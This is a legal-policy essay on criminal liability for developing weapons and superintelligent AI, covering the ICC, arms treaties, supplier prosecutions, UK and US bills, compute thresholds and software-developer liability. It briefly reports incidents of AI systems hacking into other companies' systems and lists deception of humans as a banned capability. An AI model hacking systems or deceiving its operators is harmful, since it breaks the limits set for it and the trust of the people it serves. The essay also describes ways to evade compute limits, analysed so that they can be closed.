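The *1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, which created the ICC, limits the court to "the most serious crimes of concern to the international community as a whole", namely genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Specific weapons appear only in the list of war crimes in Article 8, which makes it a crime to use poison or asphyxiating gas in war. A government that only stockpiles nerve gas has not committed this crime, and neither has the company that sold it the ingredients.

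This wording goes back to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but left states free to develop and stockpile them. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) notes that most countries now consider the ban binding even on states that never joined.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Statute covers even the use of chemical weapons, which it never mentions by name. According to Oxford Law Faculty's *Professor Dapo Akande addresses the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2016), the international lawyer Dapo Akande thinks it does. Opinio Juris' *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2015) argues that it does not. The drafting history supports the sceptics. An early draft listed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the nuclear powers objected to including nuclear weapons. According to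 EJIL: Talk!, other states then felt it would be hypocritical to ban only the weapons that poorer countries could afford, so the negotiators dropped all three.

Akande probably has the better argument on chemical weapons, because nerve gas is an asphyxiating or poisonous gas on any normal reading. His argument would be harder to make for a virus. States later amended the Statute to add biological weapons, which they would have had less reason to do if the original text had covered them. The amendment also applies only to using the weapons. Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Rome Statute Campaign Update* (2025) reports that Spain ratified it in October 2025.

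A supplier who provides the means for a crime can still be guilty of assisting it under Article 25 of the Statute, but only if somebody commits or attempts the crime and the supplier acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A dealer who cares only about profit may not meet the purpose requirement. A separate clause covers people who knowingly contribute to a group's crime, but it also requires the group to commit or attempt the crime.

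### What arms treaties require of national law

The ICC cannot try developers and suppliers, so national courts have to do it. Arms treaties differ widely in what they require national law to punish.

| Instrument | What states must do in national law | Extradite-or-prosecute duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nothing specific to criminal law | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972, Article IV | Prohibit and prevent development, production and possession on their territory; no mention of criminal penalties | No |
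| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993, Article VII | Pass penal legislation that covers people and companies on their territory, and their own nationals abroad | No |
| Test-Ban Treaty, 1996, not in force | Prohibit people and companies from carrying out nuclear explosions; no mention of criminal penalties | No |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | Prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or supplying nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; punish export control violations with criminal or civil penalties | No |
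| Nuclear Terrorism Convention, 2005 | Make it a crime to possess radioactive material, or make a device, with intent to kill, injure or cause serious damage | Yes |
| Maritime protocol, 2005 | Make it a crime to ship such weapons knowingly, or to ship equipment or software intended for making them | Yes |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017, Article 5 | Take measures, including penal sanctions, against prohibited activities by people under their jurisdiction | No |

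The Chemical Weapons Convention has the clearest penal clause of the older treaties, but Meselson and Robinson (2004) describe a gap in it in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*. If a Belgian chemist makes nerve gas in one country and then moves to another, the Convention does not require the second country to be able to try him, since he is a foreigner who acted elsewhere. It also has no extradition clause. Meselson and Robinson also wrote that only a minority of states had passed any criminal laws on these weapons.

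Resolution 1540 binds all UN members, whichever treaties they have joined, but its list of forbidden activities applies only to people acting without a state's lawful authority. The list would cover Khan if, as Albright and Rietz concluded, he supplied Libya without his government's permission, but not scientists openly employed in a national weapons programme. An AI treaty that copied this definition would not cover the test engineer, who acts on written orders from a ministry.

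The maritime protocol comes closest to a general offence of supplying a weapons programme. Its definition of transport includes arranging a shipment, so brokers can commit the offence too. The offence would have covered the people who sent centrifuge parts to Libya on the BBC China, but states adopted the protocol two years after that shipment. The protocol also covers only transport by sea, so a broker who sent the same parts by air would not commit this offence.

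### Suppliers convicted through later atrocities

Courts have convicted suppliers of war crimes only after others used their goods in an atrocity. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm distributed Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide that the SS also used to murder people in gas chambers. Tesch and his co-defendants said they had thought the SS wanted it for killing lice. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members they had to be sure of three facts: that Allied nationals had died from the gas, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing people.

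The first two were hardly in doubt, so the case depended on knowledge. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch wrote that he had proposed that officials use the gas to kill Jews. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, probably because he had no influence over the sales.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical has ordinary uses in the textile industry, but Iraq turned it into mustard gas, which it used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. JURIST's *European rights court rejects appeal of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2010) puts the quantity at 1,100 tons. In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised the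 sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut six months because the proceedings had lasted so long.

Both courts acquitted Van Anraat of complicity in genocide. According to The Irish Times' *Dutch court rules killing of Iraqi Kurds was genocide*, the trial judges noted that he made all his deliveries before the attack on Halabja in March 1988, which killed about 5,000 Kurds. The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* explains that the prosecution had not proved he knew Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population. But he knew enough to be guilty of the war crimes, since the appeal court found that he knew the weapons could and would be used against Iraq's enemies, as *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* reports.

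Van Anraat then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. He argued that the Netherlands could not convict him of complicity because it had no jurisdiction over the Iraqi leaders who had committed the crimes. The court rejected his application and found that, when he supplied Iraq, using chemical weapons in war was already a crime under customary international law, the unwritten law that states accept as binding (International Crimes Database's *Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat. v. The Netherlands*).

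If Iraq had made the mustard gas and never used it, van Anraat would not have been guilty of a war crime. Switzerland, by contrast, makes development itself an offence, and a Swiss court convicted the Tinners of helping to make nuclear weapons even though Libya never built one. But Urs Tinner's sentence was only 50 months.

The same rules would apply to a supplier of AI. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) imagines a software engineer at an intelligence agency who writes an algorithm to spread incitement against an ethnic minority, knowing it will worsen their persecution. Existing law on helping or instigating crimes could cover him. But Coco notes that international courts generally require a guilty state of mind that is hard to prove. The test broker would risk prosecution only if his buyer used the servers in an atrocity and he had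 known of the plan. Knowing that the servers were going to China would not be enough.

### The Harvard Sussex draft

In 1996 the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group that Meselson and Robinson directed, began drafting a treaty to close the gap they had found. The lawyers James Crawford, John Dugard and Philip Heymann helped with the version published in December 1998. The treaty would make it a crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use a biological or chemical weapon. It would also be a crime to order someone else to do so, or to help or encourage them in any way.

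The draft's main innovation was to require every member state to give its courts jurisdiction over any suspect found on its territory, whatever his nationality and wherever he had acted. If told that a suspect might be there, the state would have to investigate and, if the facts justified it, detain him. It would then have to extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors "without exception whatsoever". The Belgian chemist could then live safely only in a country that had not joined the treaty or would not enforce it.

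A defendant who reasonably believed that the convention did not prohibit his conduct would not be guilty. This defence would protect researchers who work on vaccines or protective equipment. Acting on a superior's orders would not be a defence.

The draft got a fairly warm reception in Europe. The Netherlands presented it to an EU legal working group in January 2002, and the delegates agreed to pass it on to their governments with the favourable comments it had received. Britain included the idea in a consultation paper that April, and in November the Foreign Office called it an idea that it "would be ready to see taken forward". But states never adopted the draft, and no government seems to have explained publicly why.

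One likely reason is that governments had easier measures to pursue. In December 2002 the British foreign secretary told Parliament that international attention would now focus on the practical measures just agreed at a conference on the Biological Weapons Convention (Straw, 2002). Sixteen months later the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which required every state to legislate against terrorists and private suppliers but did not require governments to arrest each other's officials.

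That last obligation was probably the harder one to accept. According to EJIL: Talk!, states negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1990 argued even over whether each should have to apply its criminal law to its own nationals abroad. The Harvard Sussex draft went much further, and under it a visiting general or weapons scientist from a powerful country could have faced arrest in any member state.

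### Superintelligence as a crime against humanity

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has suggested a more ambitious approach. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training above a set amount of computation. In a footnote, MIRI says states "may wish to explore" extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately seek superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The suggestion is tentative and the treaty does not depend on it, but it is worth examining because, if superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI believes, trying to build it looks like the gravest crime imaginable.

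The proposal's first difficulty is the definition of crimes against humanity in Article 7 of the Rome Statute. It covers acts such as murder, enslavement or torture, committed knowingly as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The attack must involve many such acts and follow the policy of a state or organisation. A training run injures nobody while it is under way, and the people running it usually hope the result will be useful.

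Prosecutors would also struggle to prove intent. The Statute generally requires the accused to mean to cause a result or to know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. An engineer who agrees with them and keeps working may be very reckless, but he expects people to survive. The crime would apply to almost nobody if "at the expense of the people of Earth" means that he must intend harm, but if accepting a risk is enough, it would be much broader than any existing crime against humanity.

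MIRI's proposed treaty presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at building superintelligence. This presumption makes sense between states, because inspectors cannot observe intent directly. But the Rome Statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, so ICC prosecutors would have to prove that each defendant aimed to build superintelligence.

States are free to write a new crime that requires no attack, and the Statute already punishes public incitement to genocide even if no genocide follows. But the member states would have to amend the Statute to add such a crime, because Article 22 requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and prohibits them from extending a definition by analogy. Van Anraat lost in Strasbourg because the crime he had assisted was already well established in customary law, whereas no such custom exists against building AI.

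Amending the Statute is slow. The Court had 125 member states in May 2026, according to Wikipedia's *States parties to the Rome Statute*. If they could not reach consensus, at least 84 would have to vote for the new crime. The crime would then apply only among states that accepted it. The Court could not try nationals of a member that refused, or anyone who committed the crime on that member's territory.

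States have been slow to accept much less controversial changes to the Rome Statute. They agreed on a definition of aggression in 2010, but only 49 had ratified it by September 2025, according to crimeofaggression.info's *Status of Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments* (2025). A 2015 amendment would delete a clause that lets new members opt out of war crimes jurisdiction for seven years. It needs ratification by seven-eighths of the members, or 110 of the 125. The UN Treaty Collection's *Amendment to article 124 of the Rome Statute* lists 27 ratifications.

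Even a quick amendment would not cover the United States or China, which Scher and colleagues describe as the centres of most frontier AI development. Neither country belongs to the Court, which can normally act only if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a national of one. The Court therefore has jurisdiction over an American who commits one of the existing crimes in Germany. But when members added new weapons crimes in 2010, they recorded their understanding that nationals of non-members would be exempt, and they would probably do the same for AI.

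The UN Security Council can refer a case from any country to the International Criminal Court, but the United States and China can each veto the referral. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria, where chemical attacks were killing people.

The Court would therefore reach the wrong people. Germany is a member, so if it accepted the amendment, prosecutors could at least investigate the unpaid developer in Berlin. They could not investigate the engineer who led the training run if his country stayed out. His yearly trip to Europe would not change that, because visiting a member state does not give the Court jurisdiction over what someone did elsewhere.

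States could avoid the amendment rules by creating a separate tribunal. In November 2023, Syrian victims' groups asked for one to prosecute chemical attacks, and EJIL: Talk! argues that states could pool their powers to prosecute and delegate them to it. In principle, states could do the same for AI development, but the tribunal would have only the powers its founders had. If the United States and China were willing to hand over their engineers, they could also try them in their own courts.

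### A treaty crime tried in national courts

An AI treaty could define the offence and require every member to punish it, as the Harvard Sussex draft would have done for chemical and biological weapons. Article IX of MIRI's draft already requires each state to pass laws that penalise banned research, but it does not require a state to arrest a foreigner who did the research elsewhere. Adding a duty to extradite or prosecute such people would do far more than the footnote about crimes against humanity.

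That duty would make the engineer's conference trip risky for him. His presence would require the host country to investigate him, even though he was a foreigner and had trained the model abroad. If the treaty also covered suppliers, Malaysia would have to extradite the broker or submit his case to its own prosecutors. Unlike Resolution 1540, the treaty would have to apply to people working for governments, or the engineer would again escape prosecution.

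It should also include the Harvard Sussex defence of reasonable belief, because a programmer may not know how much computation a training run spread over dozens of sites has used, whereas a chemist can find out whether a flask contains nerve gas.

Meselson and Robinson would object that purely national laws are difficult to harmonise and don't express universal condemnation. Harmonisation is less of a problem if the treaty itself defines the offence. The objection about condemnation has some force, because treating a person as an enemy of all humanity expresses stronger condemnation than charging them with a licensing offence. But building superintelligence is not yet universally condemned, and Scher and colleagues concede that even the political will for an agreement is missing.

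A more serious weakness is that a state can protect its own people. The engineer's government could refuse to join, or it could join and pass his case to prosecutors who drop it, since the duty is only to consider a prosecution in good faith. Either way, he would be safe while he stayed at home. The United States and China might still find this arrangement easier to accept than the ICC, because their own courts would try anyone they chose not to extradite. But their researchers would risk arrest when travelling to other member states, and governments have already been reluctant to accept that risk with chemical weapons.

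## How an offence of unauthorised AI training could be defined

Before a national court could try the test engineer for his training run, a legislature would have to define an offence that covers it. The law would have to specify what people may not do, how large or capable a system must be before the ban applies, what the accused must have known, what defences are available, and the maximum sentence. The existing drafts differ on almost all of these points.

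### Four drafts

The most detailed draft is the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to Parliament on 8 September 2026. It is a private member's bill, so it has little chance of passing without government support, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it would not get any. The clause numbers below come from the May 2026 draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The definition of superintelligence in the bill before Parliament, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, differs from the May wording only in having "capability" instead of "capabilities".

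Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It was still in committee in November.

As filed in December 2025, Tennessee's chatbot bill, SB 1493, would make it a crime to knowingly train AI to do things such as encourage suicide, provide emotional support or act as a companion. MIRI's proposed international agreement would ban training runs above a certain size and leave the penalties to each country.

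| | UK bill | US bill | Tennessee SB 1493, as filed | MIRI's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, or facilitating its development | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence; developing advanced AI during a pause | Training AI for listed uses | Training above a set size |
| Threshold | Ability to overpower the British state | Superhuman ability in most fields, or ability to destroy or disempower humanity; 10^25 operations for the pause | None | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; reporting from 10^22 |
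| State of mind | Intent or "reckless disregard" for development | Recklessness | Knowledge | Left to states |
| Maximum for a person | Life | 20 years | 60 years | Left to states |

### Defining the system by what it can do

Clause 3 of the UK bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This wording avoids any comparison with human intelligence. But nobody can safely test whether a system could neutralise the army, and prosecuting its developers after it had done so would be too late to prevent the harm.

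The US definition compares AI with human performance, and its wording changed within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published in early September, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the sponsors' definition covered AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A system that equals an average adult at many kinds of office work would arguably meet the first definition but not the second. Neither definition specifies whether to compare the system with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

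Capability definitions are also hard to apply because developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Both bills therefore also target abilities that a system might acquire on the way to superintelligence. The UK bill lists four "precursor skills" that an AI can carry out without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Under clause 7, work designed to materially improve one of these skills counts as work designed to facilitate superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the American equivalents, which include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions.

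The UK bill also makes working on automating AI research a separate crime. Under clause 14, prosecutors must prove intent but need not prove that the work was likely to lead to superintelligence. Clause 18 sets the same penalties as for building superintelligence, up to life imprisonment.

### Calculating the size of a training run

A limit on computation avoids these problems because a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it. The developer multiplies the number of chips by each chip's speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice (the utilisation), and the running time in seconds.

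Suppose that each of the test broker's 100 servers holds eight H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the 800 chips run at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

800 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is two and a half times MIRI's limit but only a quarter of the US one, which would pause systems trained on 10^25 operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The broker's servers would need about a year to reach the US limit.

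The broker's servers would need about ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the size of the engineer's run. To finish in 90 days, he would have needed about 32,000 of the same chips, or forty sites as large as the broker's. So the broker's servers can only have done a small part of the work, and the rest must have been done at other sites that the developer's software connected.

Investigators can check the result by a second method if they find the model. A common rule of thumb is that training computation is about six times the number of parameters (the values set during training) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens needs about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as in the example.

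The utilisation figure would probably be the easiest to challenge in court. If the defence could show that the chips in the example achieved only 15 per cent, because of faults or slow connections between sites, the total would drop to 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's limit. The law would also have to specify how to count operations at lower precision, which the same chip performs faster. These disputes matter only close to the threshold. The engineer's run was a hundred times MIRI's limit, so he would still be guilty even if the prosecution's estimate were ten times too high.

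### Ways around a limit on computation

The simplest way around a limit is to split the run. The 90-day run could become three 30-day runs of 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP each, with each run continuing from the model the last one produced. A law can prevent this by counting all the computation that went into the final model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations.

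Splitting the work between companies is harder to prevent. Three firms could each train a model below the limit, and a fourth could combine the models or train a new one on their outputs. If the firms had agreed to this in advance, prosecutors could charge them with conspiracy. Without such an agreement, the fourth firm might not know how much computation the others had used, so a fair law would require proof that it knew.

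Developers could also spread their chips across many sites. MIRI's draft requires registration only of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but fifty of them linked together could do it in 36 days if the links did not slow them down. This would be illegal because MIRI's definition treats chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to find out that the fifty sites were connected.

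The offence must also specify how to count fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. A student might adapt it with another 10^20 FLOP, which would take one H100 about three days. If the law counts the total, the student has exceeded both the American and the MIRI limits despite adding very little computation. If it counts only the student's own training, a laboratory could stop just below the limit and let another company finish the model. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training of this kind, which the broker's servers would reach in under four days. This is a sensible compromise because it exempts the student but not a serious attempt to turn an existing model into a much more capable one.

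Better algorithms are the most serious difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a run of 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^24 today, and the legal limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level to have the same effect. MIRI's draft allows its thresholds to change and bans some research into more efficient training. But in a criminal law, each new limit can apply only to later conduct, and developers need time to learn about it.

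A law could require a licence for training above a computation limit and then require tests of what the resulting model can do. Developers would know in advance whether they needed permission, and regulators could still stop a model that turned out to be more dangerous than expected for its size. The US bill partly follows this approach by combining a pause based on computation with a ban based on capability. After the pause, firms would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

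### Reckless people who never noticed the risk

Few AI developers would admit to intending to build a system that could overpower the state, so requiring proof of that intention would make convictions rare. The UK bill therefore also punishes "reckless disregard", which clause 8 defines more widely than ordinary recklessness. The definition also covers people who failed to give "due consideration" to a substantial risk when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have. Someone who never noticed the danger could be guilty, although most lawyers would call that negligence.

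English courts have moved away from this approach. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The trial judge had to tell the jury to decide whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable adult. The House of Lords quashed the convictions because a person is not reckless about a risk he hasn't noticed. Parliament can choose a different rule for AI, but a life sentence for carelessness would be very unusual.

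The bill also contains two presumptions. If someone's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court must presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. If the person also broke the safety rules the government would issue under clause 13, and the breach is connected with that risk, the breach is enough to prove reckless disregard unless there is evidence to the contrary. A breach on its own would lead only to a fine.

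For example, a British security company might train a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks, and the model might become much better at breaking into them without human direction. If the company had also failed to filter its training data as the rules require, prosecutors could argue for a conviction with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment without separate evidence that the model was anywhere near superintelligence. The presumption about breaking the rules is explicitly rebuttable, but the one about substantial risk has no such wording. A court would probably let the company challenge the presumption of substantial risk anyway, but the text should make this clear.

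Supporters of the bill can reply that nobody can prove in advance how dangerous a system will become, so prosecutors need some help for the law to work before a disaster. That is a good reason to punish recklessness, but not to treat every improvement in hacking ability as a substantial risk of superintelligence. It would be fairer to require proof that the developer knew about test results or warnings pointing to such a risk. Under clause 8, courts must already consider whether the accused ignored them.

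Tennessee's draft requires knowledge, a stricter standard than recklessness, but this does little to narrow the offence. A company that trains a general-purpose chatbot knows that people will turn to it for comfort, and the bill mentions open-ended conversation as a kind of emotional support. As filed, the bill would put almost any developer of a major chatbot at risk of prosecution for a Class A felony, which carries at least 15 years in prison.

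### Should junior staff be liable?

Clause 22 of the UK bill treats anyone who participates in activities that contribute to another person's offence as having committed it too. The participant need not have known about the offence. Individuals have a defence if they can show that they had no intention of taking part in activities that might contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

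A defendant must meet all three conditions. For example, a technician in a Manchester data centre might replace faulty chips during a banned training run. She doesn't know what the customer is training, but there have been rumours, and she has never asked. She would easily satisfy the first condition, but she might fail the second because of the rumours and the third because she never asked. Under the Human Rights Act, a court might reduce her burden to pointing to some evidence for her defence, and the prosecution would then have to disprove that defence. But the offence as drafted carries the same maximum sentence for her as for the head of the laboratory. Her junior role matters only at sentencing, when the judge must consider how much control each offender had.

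The bill requires the government to create a self-reporting scheme for accidents and a whistle-blowing scheme with immunity for people who act in good faith. But the immunity is from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, and the main offence, developing superintelligence, is in Part 2. On a literal reading, a whistle-blower could still be prosecuted for it. This looks like a drafting mistake that would be easy to correct.

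The US bill appears to spare most junior employees. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison sentences would apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who act recklessly. Oddly, a programmer who trained a banned model at home could get 20 years, while an engineer who did the same work for a large company might face no prison sentence if he made no important decisions.

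Charging some junior staff could be justified. A large training run depends on engineers whom a company can't replace quickly, and the threat of prison would give them a reason to refuse. Weapons laws don't exempt junior staff. The US Atomic Energy Act, for instance, applies to anyone who knowingly participates in developing an atomic weapon. But a technician who replaces chips is much less likely to know the size of a training run than somebody who machines parts for a bomb is to know what they are for.

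The best rule would charge those who order or direct a run, and anyone else who makes a substantial contribution while knowing that it is unlicensed. Under this rule, the technician in Manchester would not be guilty, but the test engineer would be if his own country adopted it, because he led the run and knew its size. The UK bill could not cover the engineer, because clause 38 excludes work done wholly outside the United Kingdom. If he had worked for a British ministry, the ban would apply, because it binds the Crown under clause 11. The penalties and inspection powers are in a different part of the bill, which has no such clause, so a government laboratory might still argue that inspectors had no right to enter.

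### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe their 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, both in their summary and in the 3 September announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who develops an atomic weapon without authority faces 25 years to life in prison. That minimum is longer than the maximum for developing a superintelligence. A separate federal statute allows a life sentence for knowingly developing a biological weapon.

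The sponsors may have had other nuclear offences in mind. Helping the nuclear weapons programme of what US law calls a "foreign terrorist power" carries up to 20 years in prison, as does unlawfully possessing or transferring nuclear material if it causes no death or serious injury. Twenty years is also the maximum under ECRA, so the bill would punish someone who builds a superintelligence about as severely as someone who smuggles the chips for it. Anyone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone should find that too lenient.

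The British bill is closer to the country's weapons laws. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 sets a maximum of life imprisonment for developing a nuclear weapon, and earlier British statutes set the same maximum for chemical and biological weapons. The 2001 Act lets the government authorise work on nuclear weapons, but the AI bill has no exception for the state. Sobel's reason, given in PoliticsHome, is that a superintelligence would threaten the country that built it rather than be a weapon it could use.

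The weapons statutes are also easier to apply. Under US law, a device is an atomic weapon only if its principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a weapon prototype or a weapon test device, so a power station doesn't qualify even though it also relies on a chain reaction. The AI bills have no equivalent test. A model built to find new medicines could be illegal because of what else it can do, and clause 7 of the UK bill rules out good intentions as a defence to intentional development.

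Both bills would impose severe penalties on companies. The British bill would set a maximum fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if the offence continued. The court would also have to order forfeiture of the model and any data, code and hardware relevant to the offence, and would usually have to order their destruction. The US bill's sponsors call their sanction a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means dissolving the company and cancelling its charter.

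### Vagueness, overbreadth and research

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered earlier crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to apply that phrase to an imagined typical version of each crime rather than to the defendant's actual conduct. The Court added that it saw no general problem with laws that apply a substantial-risk test to what a person actually did.

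This helps the AI bills to some extent, since a jury would consider a particular system and what its developers did. But jurors can decide whether driving at 100 miles an hour was dangerous because they know how cars crash, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. Expert witnesses would disagree about how close a given model was to it. A requirement of knowledge or recklessness helps only if the accused could tell what the law covered. The capability test would be much less vague if the regulator published specific tests and told developers before training whether their plans were lawful.

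The bills may also cover too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits that the US bill would ban. The September announcement from Sanders's office is good evidence for this, because it cited incidents in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' systems. Those incidents would also be evidence that current models have the hacking skill covered by the UK bill.

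Casar responds that the US bill would not pause all AI systems. The sponsors could add that they deliberately cover models that behave like this because they want to stop further work on them. This is coherent for hacking, but less so for deception. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so a ban on systems that can deceive humans would cover nearly all chatbots unless the final text limited it, for example to systems that deceive their own operators.

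These offences could also apply to safety researchers, who sometimes train a model to hack as well as it can to find out how dangerous it is. Without that training, a weak result might only mean that nobody had tried hard enough. Under the UK bill, the training could count as work designed to improve a precursor skill, and the bill rules out the defence that it was part of research for another purpose. Researchers who followed every safety rule would be more likely to avoid conviction for recklessness, but prosecutors could still charge them with intentional facilitation.

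Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the ban proposed in the US bill. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". One such approach would be to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets laboratories make small amounts of nerve agents for medical and protective research under declared limits. An AI law could license named laboratories to train models for safety tests, on condition that they keep the models isolated and delete them afterwards. Researchers who complied with the licence would have a complete defence, whatever abilities the model turned out to have.

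## Liability of people who write decentralised software

The UK bill would punish people who contribute to a banned AI project, which could include a programmer whose software somebody else used for one. No court has yet decided whether writing training software can make a person guilty in this way. The closest cases concern cryptocurrency mixers, which are programs that hide where digital money came from. Courts in the Netherlands and the United States have convicted four people who developed two of these programs, Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet.

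### When a supplier becomes an accomplice

Making a tool that criminals use is not normally a crime, even if the maker knows they use it. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers were not part of the distillers' conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. Morphine, unlike sugar, was a restricted product, and the company had encouraged large orders with discounts. The Court concluded that the company wanted the illegal trade to continue.

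A programmer who only publishes code is in a similar position to the sugar sellers. Someone who runs a service, such as a server that users depend on, helps them each time they use it. Profiting from the users isn't a crime in itself, but prosecutors can present it to the jury as a motive. Agreeing with users to help them commit a crime is conspiracy, even if the tool is an ordinary one.

### Roman Storm's trial

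Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched Tornado Cash in 2019 on Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can trace payments. Users deposit money into a shared pool. To withdraw it to a new address, they prove mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain. In 2020 the founders gave up their power to change these programs. But they continued to run a website that made the pools easier to use, and they owned tokens they could sell if the service became popular.

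Storm went on trial in New York in 2025 for conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), both sides seemed to accept that he had not laundered any money himself and that he knew criminals were using the service. They disagreed about whether he was a willing participant. Prosecutors argued that he had knowingly moved more than $1 billion in criminal money, according to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. They said he had kept going after the FBI publicly blamed a huge theft on the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers, and that the founders had cashed out more than $12 million. The defence replied that most users were law-abiding and that the founders had tried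 to block some who were not.

On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting count, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two.

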